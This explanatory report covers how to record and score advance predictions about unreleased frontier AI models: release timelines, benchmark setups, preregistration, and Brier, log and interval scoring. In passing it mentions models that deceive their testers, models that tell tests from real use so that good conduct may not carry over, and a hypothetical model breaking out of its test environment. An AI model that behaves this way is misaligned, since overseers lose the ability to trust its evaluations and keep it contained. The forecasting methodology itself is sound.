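# Recording and scoring advance predictions about unreleased frontier AI models

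## What an advance prediction about a model is, and why it has to be recorded

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train such models, and for a while before each release almost nobody outside the company can use the new one. People still form expectations about how well it will write software, whether it will find security flaws on its own, and whether it will break rules when nobody seems to be checking. An advance prediction is an expectation stated precisely enough that a later result could contradict it. For example, "The next model will solve between 60 and 70 percent of the problems in this test, under these conditions" is an advance prediction, while "The next model will be much better at mathematics" is too vague to be clearly contradicted.

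The developer or outside researchers, testers and forecasters can make such a prediction. It is registered when its author fixes it in a dated record before they could have known the outcome. That last condition causes most of the difficulty because people learn the outcome at very different times.

### From plan to release

Before training a new model, a developer's staff plan how much computing power to use, what data to train on, and what to change in the design. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the frontier developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes research and testing teams reviewing planned training runs to identify those likely to bring a jump in capability. At this stage there are no results, and usually only the staff know the plan.

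Pretraining comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Meanwhile, staff watch the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text (lower is better, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale). These are the first results, and only insiders see them. Insiders can learn something about the finished model from them, but the Frontier Model Forum calls it challenging to extrapolate final capabilities from early snapshots, the copies saved partway through training.

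Post-training turns this raw model into something people can use. The developer trains it further on chosen examples, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and typically alternates between training and testing until it is satisfied with the results. Because testing happens during development, someone who saw last week's score can predict the final score with little risk of being wrong.

Then the company uses the model internally before releasing it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, say this period lasts weeks or months. For OpenAI's GPT-4, it lasted roughly six months. For GPT-5, the known figure is the three weeks of access that the outside evaluator METR had before release, but internal use may have begun earlier.

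Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, gives an unusually full timeline. Early signs in training suggested very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. An early version went into internal use on 24 February. In testing, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. External groups, including government organisations, also tested it. Anthropic announced the model publicly on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began.

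Suppose that two people had each written down on 10 March that Anthropic's next model would break into major browsers unaided. A forecaster outside the company would have been making a bold prediction, but an employee with access to the model might have been describing something he had seen the day before. The date alone can be enough to show that a member of the public was making a prediction, but it may not be enough for an insider. "Before the result" therefore means a different date for each party. For the training team, it means before the first relevant loss figures or snapshot scores. For a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models, it means before access begins. For everybody else, it means before publication or a leak.

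Release is also less certain than it used to be. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small set of partners for defensive security work. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company's exclusive use of a model can be temporary or permanent. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a news report for Axios (Mills, 2026), describes a debate inside both companies about keeping future frontier models in-house permanently. A prediction about a model's scores "at release" may therefore never be resolved. Companies also use models that anyone can buy for sensitive internal work, so *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) keeps the term "unreleased" for models available only, or almost only, to the developer.

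### What counts as a result

People usually compare models using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. SWE-bench, for instance, consists of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. A model's result on a benchmark is a single number, which makes it an obvious thing to predict.

The number depends not only on the model but also on the test setup, meaning the software, tools, limits and instructions with which the model is tested. The same model performs differently with and without internet access, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers run and score the same benchmark in inconsistent ways. The number also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that testers use to draw out what a model can do.

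Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, gave a good example in a call for research proposals in early 2025. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, first appeared, the best models solved under 2 percent of it. OpenAI then reported 25 percent for its model o3. But o3 had used significantly more computing time, and OpenAI had run the test itself and had access to the benchmark. Anyone who had predicted "10 percent for o3 on FrontierMath" without specifying such conditions could have disputed whether the prediction had failed.

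Results can be about how a model behaves as well as what it can do. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags as its predecessor for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. A forecaster could have predicted that ratio in advance, just as they could predict a mathematics score.

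Developers publish most such figures in a system card, a document that reports a model's tests and risks at release. The card for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages, with chapters on catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, the model's conduct and its benchmark scores. Unless otherwise stated, its figures describe the final snapshot with safeguards in place, not the earlier versions that staff had been using. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world, so even someone who predicted every figure in a card correctly could be wrong about the model's effects after release.

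### Forecast or fit

Suppose a company's first three models scored 20, 30 and 42 percent on a benchmark. Before the fourth comes out, Ann fits a straight line to the three scores and writes down its prediction for the next model, 53 percent. The fourth model scores 50. Ben, who made no prediction, then finds a cubic curve, an equation with four adjustable numbers, that passes through all four scores. A reader who saw both on a chart and didn't know which came first would probably trust Ben's curve over Ann's line, which misses the last score by three points.

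But Ben's curve was certain to fit, because its four adjustable numbers can match any four scores exactly. If the fourth model had scored 35 or 90, he would have found another cubic that fit just as well. The fifth model scores 60. Ann's line, refitted to the four known scores, had predicted 61, while Ben's cubic had turned downward and predicted 48.

Even an honest forecaster who already knows the results can drift towards them when choosing which models to include, which benchmark to use and what shape of curve to draw. In the study behind *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), declaring their plans in advance drew participants' attention to how many ways a single question can be turned into a modelling task. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) attributes much of the problem to hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome predictable once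 it has happened. Vague predictions make this easier. The paper gives the example of a researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five outcomes, and afterwards decides that the one that improved was the one that mattered. Someone who predicts "a big step up in coding" can do the same with five coding benchmarks. This practice is called hypothesising after the results are known, and *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* stresses that people can do it without noticing.

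Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it matters in itself that a prediction comes before the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts all hundred in advance, also ending on heads, and gets the first 99 right. Their lists are identical, but most people would trust only the second person about the final toss. The chance of calling 99 tosses correctly by luck is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so it is far more likely that she has a reliable method, while the first person has given no evidence of one.

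John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes held that a hypothesis draws its strength from prior knowledge and the data, no matter when someone proposed it. Good examples support their view. If you draw many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and use the share of black tickets you drew to estimate the share in the urn, the data support your hypothesis very well even though you built it from them.

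The urn example works because everyone agrees on how the draws behave, but people don't agree on how benchmark scores grow from one model to the next. A reader who sees only a finished curve also can't tell how many others its author tried and dropped. Recording a dated prediction before the result partly makes up for this missing information. That is a more modest claim than the one critics of preregistration attack. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that preregistration, which means registering a plan of analysis before seeing the outcome, is not necessary for valid statistical inference and can even harm it. This may well be true of a careful analyst working alone, but it doesn't help a stranger decide whether to believe her.

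It is uncertain how much registration helps in practice. Nosek and colleagues, who favour it, concede that there is not yet enough experimental evidence, but they cite some suggestive cases. In one sample of clinical trials, the rate of positive findings dropped dramatically after researchers had to register their primary outcomes. In a sample of preregistered studies, 70 percent of the published papers left out at least one outcome variable, which readers could detect because the studies had been registered.

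Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) observed in *Reproducibility* that publication venues in AI research did not require preregistration. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers sometimes register the plan for a safety test before running it, but a fixed plan can be undesirable because flaws in a test often emerge only while it is running. The usual solution is to let people change the plan but require them to record the change and the reason for it. A forecast of the test's score needs the same treatment, because a repaired test may no longer be the one the forecaster had in mind.

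### Why the next model matters for safety

Evaluations show what a model can do on the day of the test. Open Philanthropy compared them to snapshots and said that evaluators struggle to predict what models will be capable of tomorrow. A snapshot is enough for many purposes but not for safety, because precautions take time to build and several governance schemes assume they will be ready. Under an "if-then commitment", a developer agrees to take a specific measure, such as tightening security or pausing training, if a model crosses a given capability threshold. If the developer learns that the model has crossed the threshold only once it is finished, the measure comes late.

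GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's precautions included stricter isolation, encryption of the saved copies and an evaluation that could block the model from internal use. They had to be in place well before release because, as the Frontier Model Forum explains, a model that acts autonomously or deceives its testers can be dangerous in a controlled setting, and an adversary could steal a model during training. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. A company that delays pretraining for this reason is acting on a forecast, whether or not anyone wrote it down, because the model doesn't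 exist yet.

Some dangerous situations also can't be fully rehearsed. Nobody can lawfully or safely let novices build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps them, so testers use harmless stand-ins for parts of the task. A model's conduct is hard to rehearse because models have become better at telling a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and good conduct in the test may not carry over. A developer therefore has to predict what a much stronger model will do when it first has access to real systems. A record of past predictions about things people could check gives some reason to trust predictions about things they can't, though skill at forecasting benchmark scores may not transfer. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it hoped registering performance predictions before training would become a common goal in the field.

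### The working parts

Ann's note would persuade Ann, but a stranger would need more than the note to rely on it. Each requirement that isn't met creates a particular problem.

| Part | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | A named person, team or program makes the prediction and discloses what inside information it had. | Readers can't tell a forecast from a leak, and no track record builds up. |
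| Specification | A text fixes the model, the test, the setup and the deadline. | Almost any result can pass as a success. |
| Dated record | A copy that nobody can alter proves when the prediction existed; a sealed commitment does this without revealing the content. | A fit can pass as a forecast. |
| Custodian | A person or body holds the record and controls when others may open it. | Predictions that turn out badly can disappear. |
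| Resolver | Someone decides what the outcome was, under criteria fixed in advance. | Predictors mark their own work, and disputes never end. |
| Scoring rule | A formula turns the stated probabilities and the outcomes into a score. | Overconfidence costs nothing, and nobody can compare two forecasters. |
| Publication | Every prediction appears with its outcome, failures included. | Luck looks like skill: of 20 independent guesses, each with a one-in-ten chance, at least one will come true 88 percent of the time. |

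*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) put much of this into practice on a small scale. It forecast when during training small language models would develop "induction heads", internal mechanisms that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The researchers froze each forecast in a public log before the data existed and set out beforehand what would count as failure. Four of those failure criteria were met, and the researchers reported them along with every failed prediction. One family of warning signals looked spectacular at first but failed its registered test, a result that a paper without the log could easily have left out. However, the researchers could train small models repeatedly, 466 times in the first part of the work alone. Forecasters of a frontier model get very few results to learn from, and the developer holds most of the information about them.

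## What a prediction must specify when the model does not yet exist

Forecasters have few results to learn from, and a dispute over what a prediction meant can make one of them unusable. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and ARC Prize, a foundation that builds reasoning tests, published the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model scored 100 percent in one test setup and 70.3 percent in another. A prediction of "above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3" that didn't name the setup would have been right under the first setup and wrong under the second.

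That prediction names a test and gives a number. But a usable record also has to specify which model counts, which version of the test, the setup, the elicitation and computing budget, the number of attempts, who runs the test, the dates, the forecaster's probability, and what happens if the model is never released. This is harder than for an existing model because the forecaster can't yet know the model's name, its variants, or sometimes even the setup in which people will test it.

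### Which model counts

A forecast about "the next model" can refer to different models depending on when it was written. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under 22 September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 under 28 September and Claude Haiku 5.5 under 7 October. A forecast about "Anthropic's next model" would therefore have been about Sonnet if written on 25 September and about Haiku if written on 1 October. On ARC-AGI-2, an older test made of visual puzzles, Sonnet scored 83.9 percent and Haiku 61.3. Neither was the company's strongest model, Opus, which had scored 93.3.

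Guessing an unreleased model's name doesn't help much. The GPT-5.6 models were Sol, Terra and Luna, but the GPT-6 models were Astra, Sol and Luna, so a forecast for "GPT-6 Terra" would have matched no model. One announcement can also cover several models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, presents Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Developers also release previews and revised versions under nearly the same name. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 72.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in September, and a version with "1017" added to its name scored 78.1 percent in October.

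A forecaster therefore has to define the model by a rule that others can apply to any new release. One careful attempt at such a rule comes from a related problem, the use of language models as research instruments.

### Preregistering for the next release

Researchers in many fields now use language models to label large collections of text, then run statistical tests on the labels. If the labels from the first prompt show no effect, a researcher can keep changing the prompt or settings until the result is statistically significant, and report only that version. Statisticians call this p-hacking. Preregistration normally guards against it because the data don't exist when the researcher commits to a plan. But if the model has already been released, the researcher can try different prompts and settings in private and register afterwards.

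Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose to close this gap in four steps:

1. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, trying whatever seems useful.
2. She registers that procedure and its analysis, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. She waits for the first eligible model to come out.
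4. She runs the registered analysis on that model without changing it.

The second step adapts the eight-field form of AsPredicted, a website for timestamped preregistrations. The researcher answers no to "data collected yet?" because the model that will produce the data isn't out. The hypothesis field also holds the set of eligible models and the rule for choosing among them. The dependent variable becomes a formula over valid outputs, with a definition of "valid". The conditions field holds the full prompts and settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the outputs are. The analysis field holds the exact statistical tests. The exclusions field covers how to handle unreadable answers and how many of them disqualify a model. The sample size field includes the dataset's name and version. The "other" field covers follow-up models, new model families and families that the developer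 withdraws.

The eligibility rule takes the most care. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming model families, setting thresholds that anyone can check (a price, a minimum benchmark score, a maximum rate of invalid outputs), and deciding in advance how to treat an entirely new family. Their own rule included general-purpose conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that were released after the registration and appeared on OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models. It excluded models labelled mini, lite, nano or small, and special-purpose models such as those for code or images. If several models came out together, the earliest on OpenRouter counted. The registered rule also used the word "mid-tier", which two readers could apply differently; Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both qualified.

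To test the protocol, the three researchers chose two tasks where they knew there was no effect to find. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before language models were widely available, so the true share of AI text was presumably zero. The researchers counted a result of 3 percent or more as a successful hack. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day was lower in about half of the 100 pairs, and a result of 53 percent or more counted as a hack. The researchers ran both tasks on 20 models in 11 configurations. Some changed the prompt, for instance by hinting that polished wording might be a sign of AI. Others changed the temperature or put ten items into one prompt.

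The researchers then found that a configuration that hacked one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9 percent) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7 percent). Registering the configuration with the highest rate on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far, still failed at least 60 percent of the time. By contrast, when the researchers built a true difference into the diary data, it showed up with the next model about as often as in a second run on the same model.

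Fourteen of the 20 models had already been released when the researchers registered their plan on 25 March 2026, so much of this evidence is retrospective. The first eligible model released after that was xAI's Grok 4.20, on 31 March. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the model before it, only the high-temperature setting in the diary task also hacked Grok 4.20.

Seven cases are few, and chance probably explains part of the larger figures too. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in 31 percent of trials. Of the 184 valid diary scores that Thomas and colleagues published, 44 (24 percent) crossed the 53 percent line. A configuration that crossed it on one model crossed it again on the next 27 percent of the time, which is barely more often. Many of the diary "hacks" may therefore have been luck that didn't repeat. The review hacks were more durable, since 26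 percent carried over even though only 12 percent of valid review scores crossed the line. The protocol is useful whether or not a hack was luck, because a lucky result shouldn't survive it either. But if many of the hacks were luck, their failure to repeat is weaker evidence that the protocol would stop a manipulation that reliably works on many models.

Committing in advance matters more than using a new model. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher who waited for one of those four and then searched the configurations would have found the result she wanted. Committing first causes little delay, because someone registering on a random day in the period studied would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model.

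Thomas and colleagues tried only two tasks, both with two possible answers, and four companies' models. A larger limit for forecasters is that the protocol protects research that uses models as instruments, not forecasts of what models can do. A researcher who wants diaries labelled can accept whichever competent model comes next, but a capability forecast depends heavily on which model is tested, and "the first eligible release" may be a minor one. A capability forecaster needs a tighter rule, such as a minimum price for the model, or can predict the best score that any of the developer's models will reach by a given date.

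Thomas and colleagues also describe the future model as not existing at the time of commitment. But Grok 4.20 came out six days after they registered their predictions, so it almost certainly already existed inside xAI. The protocol therefore prevents outside researchers from testing the model before they register predictions, but not researchers with inside access.

### The test and its conditions

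The two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra come from running the same model in two different software setups. In ARC Prize's Standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Other models show a gap too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and Faisal reports 49.8 and 97.5 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

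ARC Prize uses the Standard setup to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. A forecaster has to choose between them in advance or register a forecast for each. Leaving the choice to the source is risky, because ARC Prize's results table has a single figure for the GPT-6.2 family, 100 percent, with no setup listed.

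Predictions of improvement have the same problem for both models, because the two scores must come from comparable conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in the official setup. Suppose someone had predicted that OpenAI's next generation would score at least ten times as much. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 percent would meet that threshold, at almost 13 times as much, but its score in the Standard setup would not, at only eight times as much.

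A prediction must also specify elicitation, including the reasoning effort, a setting users can often adjust that governs how much a model works through a problem before acting. In the Standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent at low effort and 62.7 percent at the maximum. More effort didn't always raise the score, since the model scored 35.2 percent with reasoning switched off, twice its score at low effort. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent across all six effort levels but exceeded 99 percent only at "high", so a forecast of "above 99 percent with the adapter" would still have needed to name the effort level.

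The budget can also decide the outcome. The maximum-effort run in the Standard setup cost about $26,000 and the other Standard runs cost more, so a $20,000 cap would have excluded every Standard result but allowed four of the six adapter runs.

The number of attempts matters because repeated tries inflate a score. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent try, it solves it at least once in *k* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 50 percent, four tries raise the probability to 94 percent. Reporting the best of several runs of a whole benchmark also inflates the score, but by less. The forecaster can prevent both by specifying one attempt per task and a score averaged over a set number of runs.

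The forecaster should also specify the version of the test, because a forecast that gives only the benchmark's name may be scored on a different set of tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)" and "Terminal-Bench 4.0". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists Automation Bench 1.0.6 and "DGPval v2 (internal)" among the tests OpenAI used for GPT-6.2. Outsiders can't run an internal test, and the developer may not publish a disappointing score. The forecaster should therefore name who will run the test, whose figure counts if two disagree, and whose result will be used if the first choice publishes nothing.

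### One date for the measurement

A model's score can rise after release without any change to the model. ARC Prize's table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent, dated 9 July 2026. Twenty days later, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored far higher once the software retained the model's reasoning and condensed old context. A prediction of "below 10 percent" would have been correct on 9 July but open to dispute by the end of the month.

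If a model falls short of a predicted score, someone might still find settings that reach it, so the prediction can't be settled without a fixed measurement date. A record needs one such date, for instance 30 days after release, and the score on that date has to stand whatever anyone achieves later. It also helps to exclude setups that appear after registration. In September 2026 ARC Prize announced that it would report both Standard and adapter results from then on, so a forecaster who had predicted "the leaderboard score" in August would have found two scores.

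A score frozen in the first month after a model's release may be far below what people eventually get out of the model, which is what matters to someone worried about misuse. Forecasters can address this by registering a separate forecast for the best score by any method a year after release, while leaving the first forecast closed.

### Probabilities, and models that never arrive

A forecast of "between 60 and 70 percent" is still incomplete, because the forecaster could be nearly certain of it or think it only slightly more likely than not. She has to attach a probability to the range, or to a single event such as a score of at least 75 percent. She should also specify how scores will be rounded. Gemini 4 Argon's adapter score is 97.46 percent in ARC Prize's table and 97.5 percent in Faisal's article, so a forecast of "at least 97.5 percent" would be wrong by the table's figure but right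 by the article's.

The forecaster has to set a deadline and define release, including whether limited access, like that to Claude Mythos Preview, counts. GPT-6 Astra, for example, went first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to paying users.

If no eligible model appears in time, a forecast can reasonably be treated as either false or void, and the two treatments need different probabilities. Suppose Ann, the forecaster from the fitted-curve example, thinks a model has a 60 percent chance of coming out by June and, if it does, an 80 percent chance of passing some score. Her probability for "it will come out by June and pass" should be 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent, because a delay would make that claim false. Her probability for "if it comes out by June, it will pass" is 80 percent, because a delay would void that forecast.

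Voiding forecasts when a model isn't released can distort a forecaster's record, though it seems fairer to her. Developers may hold back a model because it is unusually capable, in which case the voided forecasts are the ones about the strongest models. If she separately registers a probability of release, her record at least shows how often models went unreleased and whether she expected it.

### From a vague sentence to a complete record

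Suppose Ann begins with "The next model will be much better at software tasks." She has in mind an invented company, Northfield, whose current flagship scores 61 percent on CodeTrial, an equally invented set of 200 programming tasks. Her first improvement is "Northfield's next model will score at least 75 percent on CodeTrial." That gives "much better" a meaning, but leaves room for nearly every dispute described above. Her finished record looks like this:

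| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Predictor and date | Ann, 7 December 2026. She has no access to Northfield's unreleased models or private results. |
| Eligible model | The first general-purpose model that Northfield opens to any paying customer after this date, at a price per word of output no lower than the current flagship's. Its name is irrelevant. Previews and revised versions of existing models don't count. |
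| Variants | If several eligible models come out on the same day, the most expensive one counts. |
| Test and version | CodeTrial 2.1, all 200 tasks. If the maintainers withdraw up to 10 faulty tasks, the rest count. If they withdraw more, the forecast is void. |
| Setup | The maintainers' standard software as it stood on 7 December 2026, without internet access. |
| Elicitation and budget | The highest reasoning effort on sale, no extra training, and at most $10 and two hours per task. A task that exceeds either limit counts as failed. |
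| Attempts | One attempt per task in each of three full runs. The score is the average of the three, rounded to one decimal place. |
| Who runs the test | The CodeTrial maintainers or, if they publish nothing in time, an outside evaluator named here. Northfield's own figure doesn't count. |
| Dates | The model must come out by 30 June 2027. The score that counts is the one on public record 30 days after release, and later results change nothing. |
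| Forecast | If an eligible model comes out in time: a 70 percent probability of at least 75.0 percent, and an 80 percent probability of a score from 68.0 to 86.0. |
| No release or no score | The score forecasts are void. Ann separately gives an 85 percent probability that an eligible model comes out in time. |

The fallback entries are useful because the cases they cover are common. Of the 20 models Thomas and colleagues tried, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave no usable results in either task and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave none for the diaries. Each extra condition makes a forecast more likely to end up void, so Ann is better off naming a backup wherever she can, as she did for the tester.

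Suppose Northfield releases its model in March under an unexpected name. The company advertises a score of 88 percent on CodeTrial, using its own software, but the maintainers measure 73.8. Ann could cite the advertised score to claim that her original sentence was right. By the terms of her record, the event she gave a 70 percent chance didn't happen, the score fell inside her 80 percent range, and the model came out in time, as she had thought likely.

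## How predictions are scored

Counting hits would give Ann two out of three on Northfield's model, because only her 70 percent forecast of a score of at least 75.0 failed. But a hit count ignores how confident she was, and forecasters can raise their hit rate by predicting only what is nearly certain. A scoring rule uses both the stated probability and the outcome. Some rules give forecasters a reason to exaggerate their confidence, so the scorekeeper has to choose the rule carefully and before the results come in.

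### Yes-or-no forecasts

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Ann therefore gets 0.49 for her threshold forecast and 0.02 for her 85 percent forecast of a release in time. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

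Under this formula, Ann can expect to do best by reporting what she believes. Suppose she thinks the probability is *p* and reports *q*. Her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Both sides multiply out to *q*² − 2*pq* + *p*. On the right, the last term doesn't depend on her report, and the squared term is zero only if *q* equals *p*. If she believes 70 percent, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 90 percent raises it to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30.

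*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Some natural-looking formulas are not proper. If Ann's penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome rather than the square of that distance, her average penalty would be 0.42 for an honest 70 percent and only 0.30 for a false claim of certainty.

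The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Log, if it happens | Log, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
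| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The two rules differ most for rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance that a model will break out of its test environment, another gives 0.1 percent, and the model breaks out. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.980 and 0.998, although the second forecaster thought the event ten times less likely. Their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The difference between two log scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the forecasters gave the outcome, an interpretation Gneiting and Raftery trace to the statistician I. J. Good.

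Log scores also give a forecast made in stages the same total as a single forecast of the combined outcome. Ann gave a 60 percent chance that a model would come out by June and an 80 percent chance that it would then pass a test. If both happen, her two log scores add up to 0.73, the same as the score for a single 48 percent forecast that both would happen. Her two Brier scores add up to 0.20, while the single forecast would get a Brier score of 0.27.

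The drawback of the log score is that it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast that assigned zero probability to what happened. MacKay (2025) describes in *Who has the best probabilities?* how his mathematics department switched its football prediction tournament to log scores. Some players who had given one result a probability of 100 percent finished with infinitely bad totals. A tournament can forbid forecasts of 0 and 100 percent, but a failed forecast of 99.99 percent will still outweigh the other scores in a short record.

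### Intervals

For a benchmark score, a range is often more useful than a threshold. The interval score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, so lower scores are better. For an 80 percent interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range. If a forecaster predicts 60 to 75 and the model scores 84, the interval score is 15 + 10 × 9 = 105. A forecaster who predicts 50 to 90 gets 40, the width of the range. If the model had scored 70 instead, the narrower range would have received the better score, 15 compared with 40.

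The multiplier is 2/α, where α is the probability that the interval should miss, so it is 10 for an 80 percent interval (α = 0.2). If a forecaster raises the top of her range by one point, this adds one point to her score whatever happens and removes ten if the outcome lies above the range. The two balance exactly when she thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a higher outcome, which is where the top of an honest 80 percent interval belongs. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that the score is constant inside the interval, so Ann's 68 to 86 scores 18 whether the model gets 73.8 or 85.

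Scores for interval forecasts need to account for the width of the intervals as well as how often they contain the result. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of how well language models forecast quantities, points out that an infinitely wide interval always contains the result. It also computes the interval score on logarithms, because otherwise questions with large numbers would outweigh the rest. Someone who forecasts both a percentage and a training cost in dollars has the same problem.

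### Calibration, sharpness and skill

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as she says they will, so that about 70 percent of her 70 percent forecasts come true. Her forecasts are sharper when their ranges are narrower or their probabilities are closer to 0 or 100 percent. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

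Suppose that half of 20 events happen. Someone who says 50 percent every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.25, but those forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Ann calls ten of the events 70 percent likely, and seven of them happen. She calls the other ten 30 percent likely, and three of them happen. Her average score is a better 0.21. Ben sorts the events the same way but says 90 and 10 percent. His overconfidence raises his score to 0.25, which is no better than saying 50 percent every time.

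Whether 0.21 is good depends on how hard the questions were. Skill compares a forecaster's score with that of a baseline forecast. For scores where zero is perfect, skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average score to the baseline's, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the baseline. Suppose a forecaster is asked 20 times whether a company's next flagship model will beat its last one on some benchmark, and the answer is yes 18 times. If she says 90 percent every time, her average score is 0.09. Her skill is 0.64 against a baseline that always says 50 percent and 0 against one that always says 90 percent. To beat the second baseline, she would need some idea of which two models would fail to beat their predecessors.

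Beating a continued trend is harder than being right. Ann's fitted line predicted 61 for the fifth model in her series, which scored 60. If the line's 80 percent interval is 56 to 66, its interval score is 10, where lower is better. An expert who predicted 50 to 70 would also be right but would score 20, twice as bad as the line. The trend already reflects the regular part of past progress, so the expert can beat it only by knowing something about this model that past scores don't show.

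Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores, which divide by the baseline's score, are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs, although this benefit shrinks as independent forecasts accumulate. With few forecasts, it is safer to use the difference between the two scores, which stays proper because the baseline's score doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports. The baseline must also be recorded from the start so that no one can pick a weak one later.

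### Few models, and benchmarks that move together

It takes many results to distinguish a forecaster's skill from luck. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of each event, say 50 percent, with one who is always ten percentage points off. The worse forecaster has about a 16 percent chance of getting the better score over 100 questions, and about a 2 percent chance over 400. A company that released four flagship models a year would take 25 years to release 100.

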